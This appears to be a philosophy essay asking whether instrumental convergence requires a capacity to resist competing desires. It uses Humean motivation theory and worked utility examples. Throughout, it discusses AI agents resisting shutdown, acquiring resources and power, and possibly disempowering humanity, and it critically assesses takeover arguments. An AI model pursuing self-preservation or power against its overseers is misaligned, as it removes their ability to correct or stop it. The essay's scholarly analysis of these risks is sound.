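# Does Instrumental Convergence Require a Capacity to Resist Competing Desires?

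## What instrumental convergence claims, and where resistance might come in

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals give agents reason to pursue the same means, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. An agent wants a final goal, or end, for its own sake, and pursues a means, or instrumental goal, because it makes an end more likely. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win a yacht race may share no ends, but both have a use for money and both need to stay alive for a while. People use the thesis mainly in the study of advanced artificial intelligence, to predict roughly what a system will do when they do not know its final goals.

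The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers built it from neural nets or theorem provers. His standard example is a robot that plays chess. Its goal includes neither survival nor money, but it has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that the robot could also use money for chess books and tutors, and he extended the same reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing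 banks.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer what a very intelligent system wants from the fact that it is intelligent, and convergence is one of the few things left to predict from. Bostrom listed five convergent means:

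- self-preservation, since an agent that is still around later can go on working for its end;
- goal-content integrity, or keeping the final goals one has now, since a future self with other goals will work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
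- resource acquisition, since space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

Many later writers add power to the list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most or all of the items are already forms of power.

Bostrom hedged several of these. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that wants others to trust its promises may have reason to alter its own final goals. The thesis concerns most goals and most situations, so exceptions like these do not refute it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis semi-formally. Suppose a utility function U scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected U. A type of strategy X is then convergent if, for the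 great majority of possible functions U (Arbital sets 90% as an arbitrary threshold), the best policy the agent can find falls within X. The definition does not require the agent to value X for its own sake. Some goals will fall outside the majority. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to hoard resources would only delay it.

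### Two claims and an inference

Bostrom's official statement of the thesis is a single sentence containing two claims, joined by the words "implying that". The first claim, about usefulness, is that attaining certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, about behaviour, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

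The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the two halves separate names. Goal Realization is the claim that several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal coming about, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. (Thorstad doubts the inference, chiefly because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.)

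One can accept Goal Realization and still ask what makes Goal Pursuit true. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds an even earlier step that needs support. Getting from "this would promote the agent's goal" to "the agent has a reason to do it" requires a principle linking the two. Most philosophers accept such a principle, and it gives the right result in simple cases. For example, if I want to stay dry and my umbrella has no holes, I have a reason to put it up. But that reason might be outweighed, perhaps because I am carrying a sleeping child, and even if putting up the umbrella is best on balance, I may not do it.

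There are more than two claims here, and they are easy to confuse. Omohundro's own wording changed over the years. In 2008 he described the drives as tendencies that would be "present", and in 2013 as tendencies that "will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote as if giving advice that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". Saying that an agent should do something is different from saying that it tends to do it or that it does it, and Omohundro explains little about how the first leads to the last.

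Bostrom appeals to intelligence to connect having instrumental reasons with acting on them. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and he says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons "and so act" in ways that serve its goals. This explains why the agent would recognise its reasons, but assumes that it would then act on them. Tarsney is more explicit about his assumptions. On his version, roughly, we can predict an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final ones, provided that the agent is minimally rational about means. In his formal model the agent faces a tree of choices and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", and treats it as an account of what instrumental rationality is. The model therefore excludes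 agents who see that a means is best and fail to take it.

In the model, an assumption supports the inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Outside the model, the inference requires the agent to have a psychology in a thin sense, meaning some process that starts from "this would help" and ends in the agent doing it. The process need not involve feelings or resemble the human one. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that research on instrumental goals has dealt with how they emerge, grow and might be kept in check, but has largely left unexamined what kind of thing they are. Arguably, the process that produces them is also largely unexamined.

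### Two candidates for the missing psychology

A desire here is any state that inclines an agent towards some outcome and hence, given its beliefs, towards some actions. A system can have desires in this sense without feeling anything. Motivational transfer occurs when wanting an end, together with a belief about what would bring it about, produces motivation for the means.

According to what we can call the transfer account, wanting the end and seeing the means is enough to give the agent a motive to take the means, and no further capacity is needed. Arbital's example is a plane ticket. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to infer, from the fact that nobody boards an aircraft without a ticket, that passengers enjoy buying tickets and that evolution gave them a drive to do it. If the trip had fallen through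 before they bought their tickets, most of them would have kept their money.

On the resistance account, wanting an end and knowing how to achieve it are not enough for an agent to pursue it reliably. The agent must also be able to resist competing desires, which are desires that favour an action incompatible with the means to some other end. For example, a woman who has decided to lose weight for her health knows that she has to eat less and is motivated to do so, but she also wants a slice of the cake on the table, and having one is incompatible with eating less. To leave the cake alone, she has to hold to her end while the desire for cake pulls the other way, and on this account the capacity to do that is distinct from wanting the end. Agents without this capacity would see what serves their ends, want to do it, and keep getting diverted.

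The two labels mark possible answers to what fills the gap in Bostrom's sentence, not established schools of thought. Both accounts allow that wanting an end can make an agent want the means. The traveller at the booking page may have nothing to resist, and in that case both describe her in the same way. They disagree about the dieter and the cake. A defender of the transfer account will say that if the dieter abstains, her desire for health (and whatever else counted against the cake) was stronger than her desire for the cake, and nothing else was at work. A critic will say that this describes the result but leaves out how she got there.

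In a footnote, Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that instrumental goals act on an AI as urges act on people, through a felt tug that "our willpower may occasionally succeed in resisting". People do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, he notes, though doing so is a fairly convergent means in modern societies. An agent can therefore pursue a means without craving it. The footnote leaves open what happens when the agent has a competing desire, such as wanting to go to the beach instead of filling out the tax return.

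The dieter shows weakness of will if she judges that she would do best to abstain and eats the cake anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it as free, intentional action against one's own judgment of what is best, all things considered. Socrates denied that this ever happens. Those who think it does can cite J. L. Austin, who imagined taking two segments of an ice-cream bombe at his college's high table when there was one for each diner. Austin noted that we often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Another encyclopedia entry, *Weakness of the Will*, describes the opposite trait, self-control, as consisting mainly in "a robust capacity" to do what one believes best when tempted to do otherwise. Theories of self-control differ on whether that capacity is anything over and above a person's desires.

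Self-control isn't always relevant when an agent passes up a useful means. Arbital notes that a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but a $400 ticket would be a better choice. The traveller who declines the expensive ticket has compared her options and found a better one, as Gallow has with his billion. The resistance account concerns only agents for whom the means is the best option by their own standards, but who have another desire that could lead them to act otherwise.

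In writing on AI safety, "resistance" usually means a system resisting its overseers, as when Omohundro's chess robot tries to stop someone from unplugging it. For the dieter, it means holding to an end against her own competing desires. A chess robot with a single goal might resist being unplugged without any inner conflict, and a system that never opposed a human instruction might still have trouble sticking to a task.

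### What "requires" might mean

The question of whether instrumental convergence requires a capacity to resist competing desires can be read in at least three ways, and answering it on one reading may not answer it on the others.

The question could be whether it is possible for an agent to pursue means to its ends without a capacity to resist competing desires. A single coherent example would show that it is. The chess robot is a natural candidate, since an agent that wants only one thing has no competing desire to resist.

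The question could also be about how reliably agents that want several things pursue the convergent means. Omohundro raised the case of a machine whose makers want it to play both chess and checkers, and which must decide before each action how to weigh the two. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that convergence scenarios tend to picture an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser, with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental ones, whereas humans and other evolved agents pursue different and even conflicting aims as the situation changes. Bostrom claims that many agents are *likely* to pursue the convergent means. For agents with mixed desires, transfer alone might not lead them to pursue those means often enough, or for long enough, to justify "likely". A dieter who abstains only when there is no cake in the house shows that abstaining is possible,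 but not that it is likely when there is cake.

Lastly, it could be a question of fact about the artificial agents that people actually build. Most are learned agents, which means that training shaped their behaviour and no programmer wrote an explicit goal and a planner to pursue it. Such an agent can end up pursuing something other than what its trainers rewarded. Thorstad cites one that learned to open chests with keys but, in places full of keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The question is then whether such agents pursue convergent means and, if they do, whether anything in them does what self-control does for the dieter.

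*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, treats instrumental convergence as the thesis that, under some conditions, capability and goal-directedness may make self-preservation or acquiring resources useful to a system. One test, InstrumentalEval, gives models six kinds of task based on the classic convergent drives. In the study, a second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and responses are sorted at a threshold of 0.5. But behaviour that fits a convergent drive does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal, or that it would behave the same way in another context. Nor does behaviour alone establish a capacity to resist competing desires. A model that passes over a distraction and carries on with its task may want the end strongly, may have some capacity to hold to it, or may be repeating a policy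 that training reinforced, without having any end in view.

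## How wanting an end leads to wanting the means

The transfer account relies on motivation passing from ends to means, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought this needed explaining even in ordinary cases. For example, a thirsty person puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst would clearly move someone to drink, but it is less clear why it would move them to push a piece of metal through a slot. The person must also have beliefs about money and vending machines, but Nagel wanted to know how those beliefs combine with thirst to produce the action. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, examines how this "motivational transfer" works.

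### The Humean theory of motivation

Answers usually start from the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. According to the modern form of the theory, an action comes from a desire together with a means-end belief, which is a belief about how to satisfy that desire. For example, a thirsty person puts a coin in a vending machine because they want a soda and believe the coin will get them one. Nothing else in their mind has to contribute. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) defended a version of this view on which the reasons that motivate people are psychological states.

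Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, claims that action requires a desire and a means-end belief but no other mental state, and that reasoning can change what people desire only if it starts from something they already desire. On this view, an agent could reason from wanting a report finished to wanting a backup of the files, but it could not reason from facts alone to a new final goal. Bostrom notes that the Humean theory would support his orthogonality thesis for this sort of reason. If beliefs never motivate by themselves, an agent can learn any amount without acquiring new motives. He adds that orthogonality could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

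Finlay lists some ways a Humean could explain the mechanism. The desire for the soda might directly motivate inserting the coin, or it might first produce a separate desire to insert the coin. People might also have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, which natural selection would presumably favour. This standing desire would be additional to wanting the soda. But it would serve to motivate taking the means, and it would not help anyone resist a competing desire.

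The theory is controversial. According to a review of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the days when this was the "standard" theory are long gone. Sinhababu defends it only as true of human beings, and thinks other possible agents might not fit it. Applying it to machines is therefore an extrapolation. This seems reasonable for a program with an explicit goal and a planner, where one part functions as a desire and another as a belief. It is less obviously right for an agent whose behaviour came out of training.

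### How strong the motivation is

If an agent wants an end more, it should want the means more, and likewise if the means is more likely to work. Sinhababu's theory includes both. Motivation increases with the strength of the desire and with the subjective probability (how likely the agent thinks it is) that the action will bring about what the agent wants, and the agent starts on whichever action it is most motivated to do. He gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits is multiplication:

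motivation for a means = strength of the desire × how much the means raises the chance of the end

Sinhababu (2018) uses almost the same product for pleasure in *Précis of Humean Nature*. He says that when people come to think something they want is more likely, their pleasure is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire times the increase in probability. Using the product for motivation as well is a modelling choice, though a fairly natural one.

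Suppose an agent wants a report finished, with strength 10 on some arbitrary scale. It thinks the report has a 0.6 chance of getting finished if it doesn't back up its files, and a 0.9 chance if it does. The motivation to back up is then 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3. The agent also dislikes delay, with strength 1, and backing up is certain to cause a delay. That leaves a net motivation of 2, so the agent backs up. It wants backups only as a means to finishing the report. If someone cancelled the report, the motivation to back up would drop from 3 to 0, and the agent would stop making backups because it dislikes delay.

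A decision theorist would get the same answer from expected utility, which adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Backing up has an expected utility of 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8, carrying on has 10 × 0.6 = 6, and the difference is again 2. This holds in general. If an agent has desires of strengths s₁, s₂ and so on for outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on, then for any two options A and B,

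EU(A) − EU(B) = s₁ × [P(E₁ | A) − P(E₁ | B)] + s₂ × [P(E₂ | A) − P(E₂ | B)] + …

Here P(E₁ | A) is the chance of E₁ if the agent does A. Each term on the right is the motivation one desire gives the agent to do A instead of B. So an agent that always does what it is most motivated to do also maximises expected utility, as the agent in Tarsney's model does by assumption.

The match holds only if the values of different outcomes add up and the strengths of desires stay constant. Values don't always add up, since someone may want a piano and want a drum kit without wanting both in the same flat. And Sinhababu thinks that vivid images of a thing amplify the desire for it, so the strength of a person's desire can change from moment to moment. The two theories also differ in purpose, since expected utility theory usually concerns what a consistent agent would or ought to choose, while the Humean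 theory concerns what causes people to act, and allows that they may act badly by their own standards.

### Raising the chance compared with what?

The figure of 3 came from comparing 0.9 with 0.6, the chance of finishing if the agent carried on without a backup. It is hard to say in general which baseline to use for this comparison. Sharadin considers several accounts of when an action "promotes" a goal by raising its probability, and finds counterexamples to them.

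One proposal is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he leaves the committee alone. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Another proposal compares doing the action with not doing it. Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances, but it still seems to promote his goal, since it guarantees that he gets the job.

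One could instead compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it, but this gives the wrong result for agents with good habits. In Sharadin's example, an academic will very probably publish regularly, so he starts with about a 0.91 chance of tenure. Publishing only sporadically would lower that chance to 0.75, so on this proposal it works against his getting tenure, even though publishing nothing would lower it to 0.001. A similar problem arises for the agent with the report. Suppose it backs up nine times out of ten. Before it chooses, its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, so backing up raises the chance by only 0.03. Multiplying by 10 gives a motivation of 0.3, which is less than its dislike of delay. The rule therefore implies that an agent that nearly always backs up is not motivated enough to do it.

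Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as contrastive, so an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action. Backing up rather than carrying on raises the agent's chance of finishing by 0.3. But if the agent could also copy its files to a server, which would give it a 0.95 chance, then backing up rather than using the server would lower the chance by 0.05. The expected utility formula already works this way, since each term compares two options.

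The instrumental convergence claim that some resource would increase the chances of achieving most goals seems to compare acquiring the resource with doing nothing, and acquiring it does well by that comparison. But an agent chooses among all its options, so predicting that it will pursue resources requires the stronger claim that, for most goals, doing so beats its other options. Sharadin concludes that accounts of promotion don't support the alarming claim that a superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, and suspects that any such reasons would be very weak. That seems a fair criticism of the general claim, but it doesn't apply to many smaller cases. For nearly any goal that depends on some files, keeping the files safe is better than leaving them at risk, unless protecting them would greatly hinder the goal in other ways. Whether acquiring extreme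 amounts of resources is also the better option depends on what else the agent could do.

### Failure or correct weighing?

Now suppose the agent could do something else instead of backing up. This alternative is worth 2.5 to the agent and leaves the chance of finishing the report at 0.6.

| Option | Value from the report | Value from other desires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | 9 | −1 | 8 |
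| Carry on writing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rival activity | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

This time the agent does not back up its files. In Thorstad's terms, a backup would still help to realise the agent's goal, but the agent doesn't pursue one. An onlooker might think the agent weak-willed, since it wants to finish the report and knows that its files are at risk, yet does something else.

But transfer has worked as before. The agent still has a motivation of 3 to back up, which falls to 2 after subtracting 1 for the delay. The other activity is worth 2.5, so the agent has weighed things correctly by its own standards. It would back up, without any new capacity, if it wanted the report with a strength of more than about 11.7 or if backing up raised its chance of finishing to more than 0.95.

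The outcome counts as a failure only if there was a mistake somewhere. The agent may have underestimated how often disks fail, it may have known about backups but not thought of them in time, or the 2.5 may have been inflated. Sinhababu says he wasted a lot of time on the internet when he should have been writing his article, because his friends' Facebook posts were more vivid to him than the long-term benefits of working. Suppose the rival activity is normally worth 1.5 to the agent, and 2.5 only while it is on the screen. By its usual standards, the agent should have backed up. As with the dieter, a defender of the transfer account can say that the stronger desire won. But the rule doesn't determine whether 1.5 or 2.5 is the right number to use, and someone who thinks agents need a capacity for resistance will say this is the kind of case they had in mind.

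### An agent with one end

If we remove the rival activity and the dislike of delay, the agent wants only to have the report finished, so it ranks its options only by how likely they make the report. The strength of the desire no longer affects the choice. If the strength were 0.01 instead of 10, the agent would still back up, because 0.01 × 0.9 is more than 0.01 × 0.6. Even a weak desire is enough when no other desire opposes it. Delay matters only if it makes the report less likely, and the 0.9 already accounts for that. Temptation would require a desire that favours doing something else, which this agent lacks.

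An agent like this could still look self-controlled, because it would stop writing in order to back up, even though it was writing for the sake of the report. Similarly, in a passage that Finlay discusses, Hume says that no other passion can control the love of gain, but that it can control itself by changing direction, since a little reflection shows that restraint will satisfy it better. A greedy person who holds back from stealing may have no other desire that opposes greed. In the same way, writing and backing up can compete for the agent's time, but both are means to the same end, so the agent can choose between them just by comparing their chances of success.

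The agent does need correct beliefs. If it wrongly thinks its disk never fails, it will skip the backup and may lose the report. To avoid this mistake it needs better information, and a capacity to resist temptation would not help.

The same reasoning explains why an agent might protect itself without having a survival drive, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Suppose the chance of the report getting finished is 0.9 if our agent keeps running and 0.2 if someone switches it off. Then its motivation to keep running is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. The motivation is 0 if a colleague would finish the report just as reliably, or if the report is already done. An agent with a survival drive would want to keep running even in those cases. Bostrom says humans often seem to value survival for its own sake. Software agents that can easily copy themselves, however, may have little reason to care about any particular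 copy.

An agent with only one end can therefore pursue convergent means without having any competing desires to resist, but most agents people want to predict have more than one end.

### Is wanting the means a new desire?

In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, his contribution to Smith and Harcourt (2004), Smith wrote that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" the non-instrumental desire and means-end belief that explain it, provided that the two are suitably related. On this view, when the agent comes to want a backup, it just has its old desire for the report plus a belief about backups, rather than a second desire.

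Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, reconstructs a popular argument about why wanting an end leads to wanting the means. Suppose Jane wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to staying healthy, and is fully rational. Then she must want to exercise, at least to some degree, rather than just being likely to. According to the argument, the best explanation is that her desire to exercise consists in her desire to stay healthy, her belief about exercise, and her rationality. If it were a separate state, it would be odd that someone with all three could never lack it.

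Cox thinks that this argument fails, but that there is a better one for the same conclusion. He compares it with an argument about beliefs about one's own mind. Some philosophers have held that if Jane believes it is about to rain, and is rational enough, then her believing that she believes it is also nothing more than those facts. Most philosophers reject that conclusion, and Cox argues that the two arguments fail for much the same reasons. The "must" does seem to have a simpler explanation. We might not call Jane fully rational unless she formed the desire to exercise, in which case the connection is guaranteed even if the desire is a separate state.

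Memory provides some evidence that an instrumental desire is separate from the desire and belief that produced it. Someone who needs batteries for a torch may write "batteries" on a shopping list and later want to buy them without remembering what they were for. They may even go on wanting them after learning that the torch is broken, until they make the connection and cross batteries off the list. If wanting batteries were just wanting a working torch and believing that batteries would help, the desire should have gone as soon as the belief did. A defender of Smith's view could reply that what's left is a plan or a habit rather than a desire, or that the old desire and belief are still there in the background. Those replies are possible, but it is more natural to say that people store some of their instrumental desires.

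The answer affects how the strength rule works. If wanting a backup is a separate desire, its strength of 3 has to replace the report's contribution. Adding the two would count the report twice, giving 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 and making the agent back up when it shouldn't. A separate desire could also persist after the report was cancelled, leaving the agent with a new competing desire from an end it no longer had. On Smith's view this can't happen, because no desire for backups is left once the desire for the report has gone.

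### Does transfer happen automatically?

Finlay thinks that being motivated towards an end already is being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. Nagel found it easy to see how a desire to drink could motivate drinking, as if being motivated towards an end meant being motivated to do it. But many ends aren't things one can do. A parent can want their children to be happy, but their children's being happy isn't something the parent can do. The desire can motivate the parent to make it the case that they are happy, and Finlay counts as a means anything that helps to make the end the case. He thinks the vending machine example looks puzzling only because "inserting a coin" is an odd description of what the person is doing. If asked, they would probably say that they were getting a drink.

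If this is right, transfer can't fail, at least while the agent is actively wanting the end. Weaker versions of the idea are fairly common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to desire something. Korsgaard, by contrast, thought we can imagine a being who works out the means to its ends but isn't motivated by the conclusion.

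According to Finlay, wanting an end guarantees at least some mental step towards it, such as looking for a means, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act. He imagines a man called Jason who wants a relationship with his brother's wife but never does anything about it, such as flirting with her or trying to undermine the marriage. When Jason gets a job offer abroad, he briefly counts the distance from her against it, and then recoils from the thought. For Finlay, that mental activity is enough for motivation. He says that people can fail to act on a desire either because other motivations outweigh it or because they resist it, but he doesn't explain there what resisting a desire involves beyond outweighing it.

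Sinhababu's version allows more cases in which someone wants an end but isn't motivated to take the means. He says that even if he knows which bus goes to the station he wants to reach, he won't be motivated to board it unless he attends to that fact in time. Both the desire and the belief have to be active at once. He thinks the desire usually brings the belief to mind, because it directs attention to whatever people associate with the thing they want. A hungry person notices food, and someone who wants to catch a train is more likely to notice the bus. But attention is limited, and people often make poor decisions because they don't think of everything relevant.

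Smith needed the desire and the belief to stand in a "suitable relation" because an agent might want the report finished, know that backups protect files, and never connect the two. For Smith, instrumental rationality is a kind of coherence between non-instrumental desires and means-end beliefs. It can be local or more global, so an agent could be coherent about its report but not about its health. Philosophers disagree about what produces this coherence. Finlay reads Smith as holding that practical reason, not the desire for the end, produces the desire for the means, though Finlay acknowledges that this is a surprising view for a leading Humean.

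If transfer requires an agent to put its desires and beliefs together, a careless version of the transfer account leaves out the capacity to do so. That capacity is different from the capacity to resist competing desires. A tired agent with nothing else to do could forget to back up its files, and an agent with the backup clearly in mind could still choose a rival activity.

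## What happens when an agent has several ends

A convergent means is useful for a wide range of ends, so giving an agent another end often gives it another reason to pursue that means. Having several ends can also make an agent less likely to pursue a convergent means, because its ends can favour different actions.

### When one means serves two ends

The agent with the report chose a rival activity worth 2.5 over a backup worth 2. Suppose it also wants, with strength 6, to preserve photographs stored on the same disk. A backup raises their chance of surviving from 0.7 to 0.9, which adds 6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 1.2 to the motivation to back up. The backup is now worth 3.2, so the agent makes one.

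| Option | Value from the report | Value from the photographs | Value from other desires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | 9 | 5.4 | −1 | 13.4 |
| Carry on writing | 6 | 4.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Rival activity | 6 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 12.7 |

The only change is that the agent has more to lose if the disk fails. The rival activity is as attractive as before and the transfer rule is the same, so the agent did not have to resist anything.

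A second end gives an agent less reason to choose a more specialised means. Suppose the agent could print the photographs. Printing would make them certain to survive and would cause the same delay as a backup, but it would do nothing for the report. Printing is worth 6 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.8. The agent would prefer printing to backing up only if its desire for the photographs had a strength of more than 30, three times that of its desire for the report. So an agent that cares about several things to a similar degree has some tendency to choose general-purpose means, and money and staying in operation are among the most general.

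A second end can also count against a means. If the agent's second end had been to answer an urgent message, and stopping to make a backup would probably have made its answer too late, the second term would have been negative. We can conclude little from the number of ends an agent has until we know how the means affects each of them.

### Ends that compete for resources

Whatever an agent spends on one end is often no longer available for another, unlike the single backup that protected everything on the disk. A simple utility function for such an agent is log X + log Y, where X and Y are the amounts it spends on each end and the logarithms are natural. The logarithms give diminishing returns, since going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 5 to 10. An agent with 10 units therefore does best to spend 5 on each end, for a utility of 2 × log 5, or about 3.22.

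Now suppose the agent can first use 2 units to double the remaining 8. It then has 16 units and can put 8 into each end, for a utility of about 4.16. A unit put into one end still can't go to the other, but the investment leaves more for both.

The result doesn't depend on the agent caring equally about its ends. If it cares nine times as much about the first, it will spend 9 units on the first and 1 on the second without the investment. With the investment, it will spend 14.4 and 1.6. Whatever the weights, an investment that doubles the remaining budget is worthwhile as long as it costs less than half the original budget. Similarly, a couple who disagree about how to spend their money may both want a pay rise.

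This depends on the agent always having a use for more. If neither end could use more than 5 units, the agent would already have enough and would gain nothing by investing. If the investment might fail and leave the agent with just 1 unit in total, it would invest only if the chance of failure was below about 17%. An agent with utility X + Y, which doesn't mind neglecting one end, would accept a chance of up to 40%. So caring about several things, with diminishing returns on each, can make an agent more cautious about how it acquires resources without removing its reason to want them.

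### Ends that the means itself offends

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and the robbery itself would conflict with some of those values, however he spent the money.

Suppose we add an end like this to the example, so that the agent's utility is log X + log Y + log Z, where Z measures how fairly it treats other people and stays at 5 as long as it cheats nobody. The same investment as before raises the first two terms by 0.94 in total, but now requires cheating someone. If the cheating would reduce Z to 1, the third term would fall by 1.61, which is more than the gain, so the agent declines. If it would reduce Z only to 3, the third term would fall by 0.51, so the agent goes ahead. Thorstad describes himself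 in roughly this way, as willing to bend his scruples from time to time but not to throw them aside for a large gain.

This is why he doubts that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Showing that money is useful for nearly every goal an agent has doesn't show that the agent will take it, because taking it affects all of the agent's goals at once.

The bank example also complicates the case for a capacity to resist competing desires. Resisting the cake helps the dieter pursue a means to her end. But if a bank clerk who has decided never to steal finds the safe open, she is tempted by the money, and if she has self-control, she will pass up a convergent means. A stronger capacity for resistance could therefore make an agent more or less likely to pursue resources, depending on which of its ends it holds to.

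### How much power?

Even Goal Pursuit is weaker than what many arguments about dangerous AI need. Most people pursue some money and some power. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most people find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad therefore defines a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

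Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar point in reply to philosophers who cite instrumental convergence as a reason to expect very powerful AI systems to destroy humanity. A father needs some power and resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he is always better off pursuing more. The convergence thesis does not specify how far an agent will pursue power or what it will give up to get it. Svarc thinks the argument needs a claim he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power, even when this destroys humanity, is the agent's best chance of getting what it wants all things considered.

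Someone might reply that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc answers that they may also have more complicated goals, which could include deferring to people, avoiding violent conflict or following certain procedures. He admits this is speculation. The possibility is enough to show a gap in the argument, but it gives little reason to think that real systems will have these goals.

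Having a scruple is also not enough if the agent will give it up for a large enough gain. The agent with utility log X + log Y + log Z will accept a 99% cut in Z, from 5 to 0.05, in exchange for slightly more than ten times the resources. It cares about fairness and would turn down most opportunities to cheat, but a large enough gain outweighs that concern. This would not happen if the benefits from X and Y levelled off, or if the agent refused to cheat below some minimum value of Z, however large the gain. So whether an AI system would have ends that count against seizing power matters less than how those ends trade off against its other ends.

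Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent values some goals so much that achieving them to a feasible degree could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He also describes "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent cares far too little about that harm. He introduces both ideas in response to an informal argument. The argument is roughly that people will soon deploy misaligned agents (agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view) and that such agents would probably pursue some values to a catastrophic degree, so catastrophic pursuit is likely.

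An agent is misaligned, in this sense, even if it only wants people to drink slightly too much green tea. That sort of misalignment is very likely but not very worrying. The argument needs agents with severe misalignment, such as swamping or underweighting, and Thorstad doesn't think the usual evidence supports this. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad put the question to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answer was that it would not infect people, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering. He concludes that a system need not be so primitive that it follows the literal wording of an instruction regardless of the consequences.

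This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the objection to a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, since a system can answer a hypothetical question correctly and then act differently on a long task where nobody raises it. The inference to Goal Pursuit faces the same difficulty in moving from what an agent recognises to what it does. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will arise and escape detection, and denies only that anyone has shown it will be severe enough.

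### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power, rather than relying on examples. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They define a state's power as roughly how well the agent could do from there on average, given uncertainty about the rewards. They show that states offering more options tend to have more power, and that moving towards those states tends to be optimal.

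Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Take any four different rewards and assign them to the four outcomes in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of these orderings, so a patient agent will stay on in the other three quarters. The theorem applies to more complicated environments, but the idea is similar. "Most" goals favour staying on in the sense that most ways of assigning the same rewards do.

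One of Thorstad's several objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anybody, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

Another objection is that the result depends on how we divide up the states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state in our example with a dozen connected states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. There the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and it can never leave. Now 12 of the 15 places where the agent could settle are in Dreamland, so 80% of the shuffles favour going there. If the counting argument is sound, we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is unsound, perhaps because any sensible agent would see little difference between the Dreamland states, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

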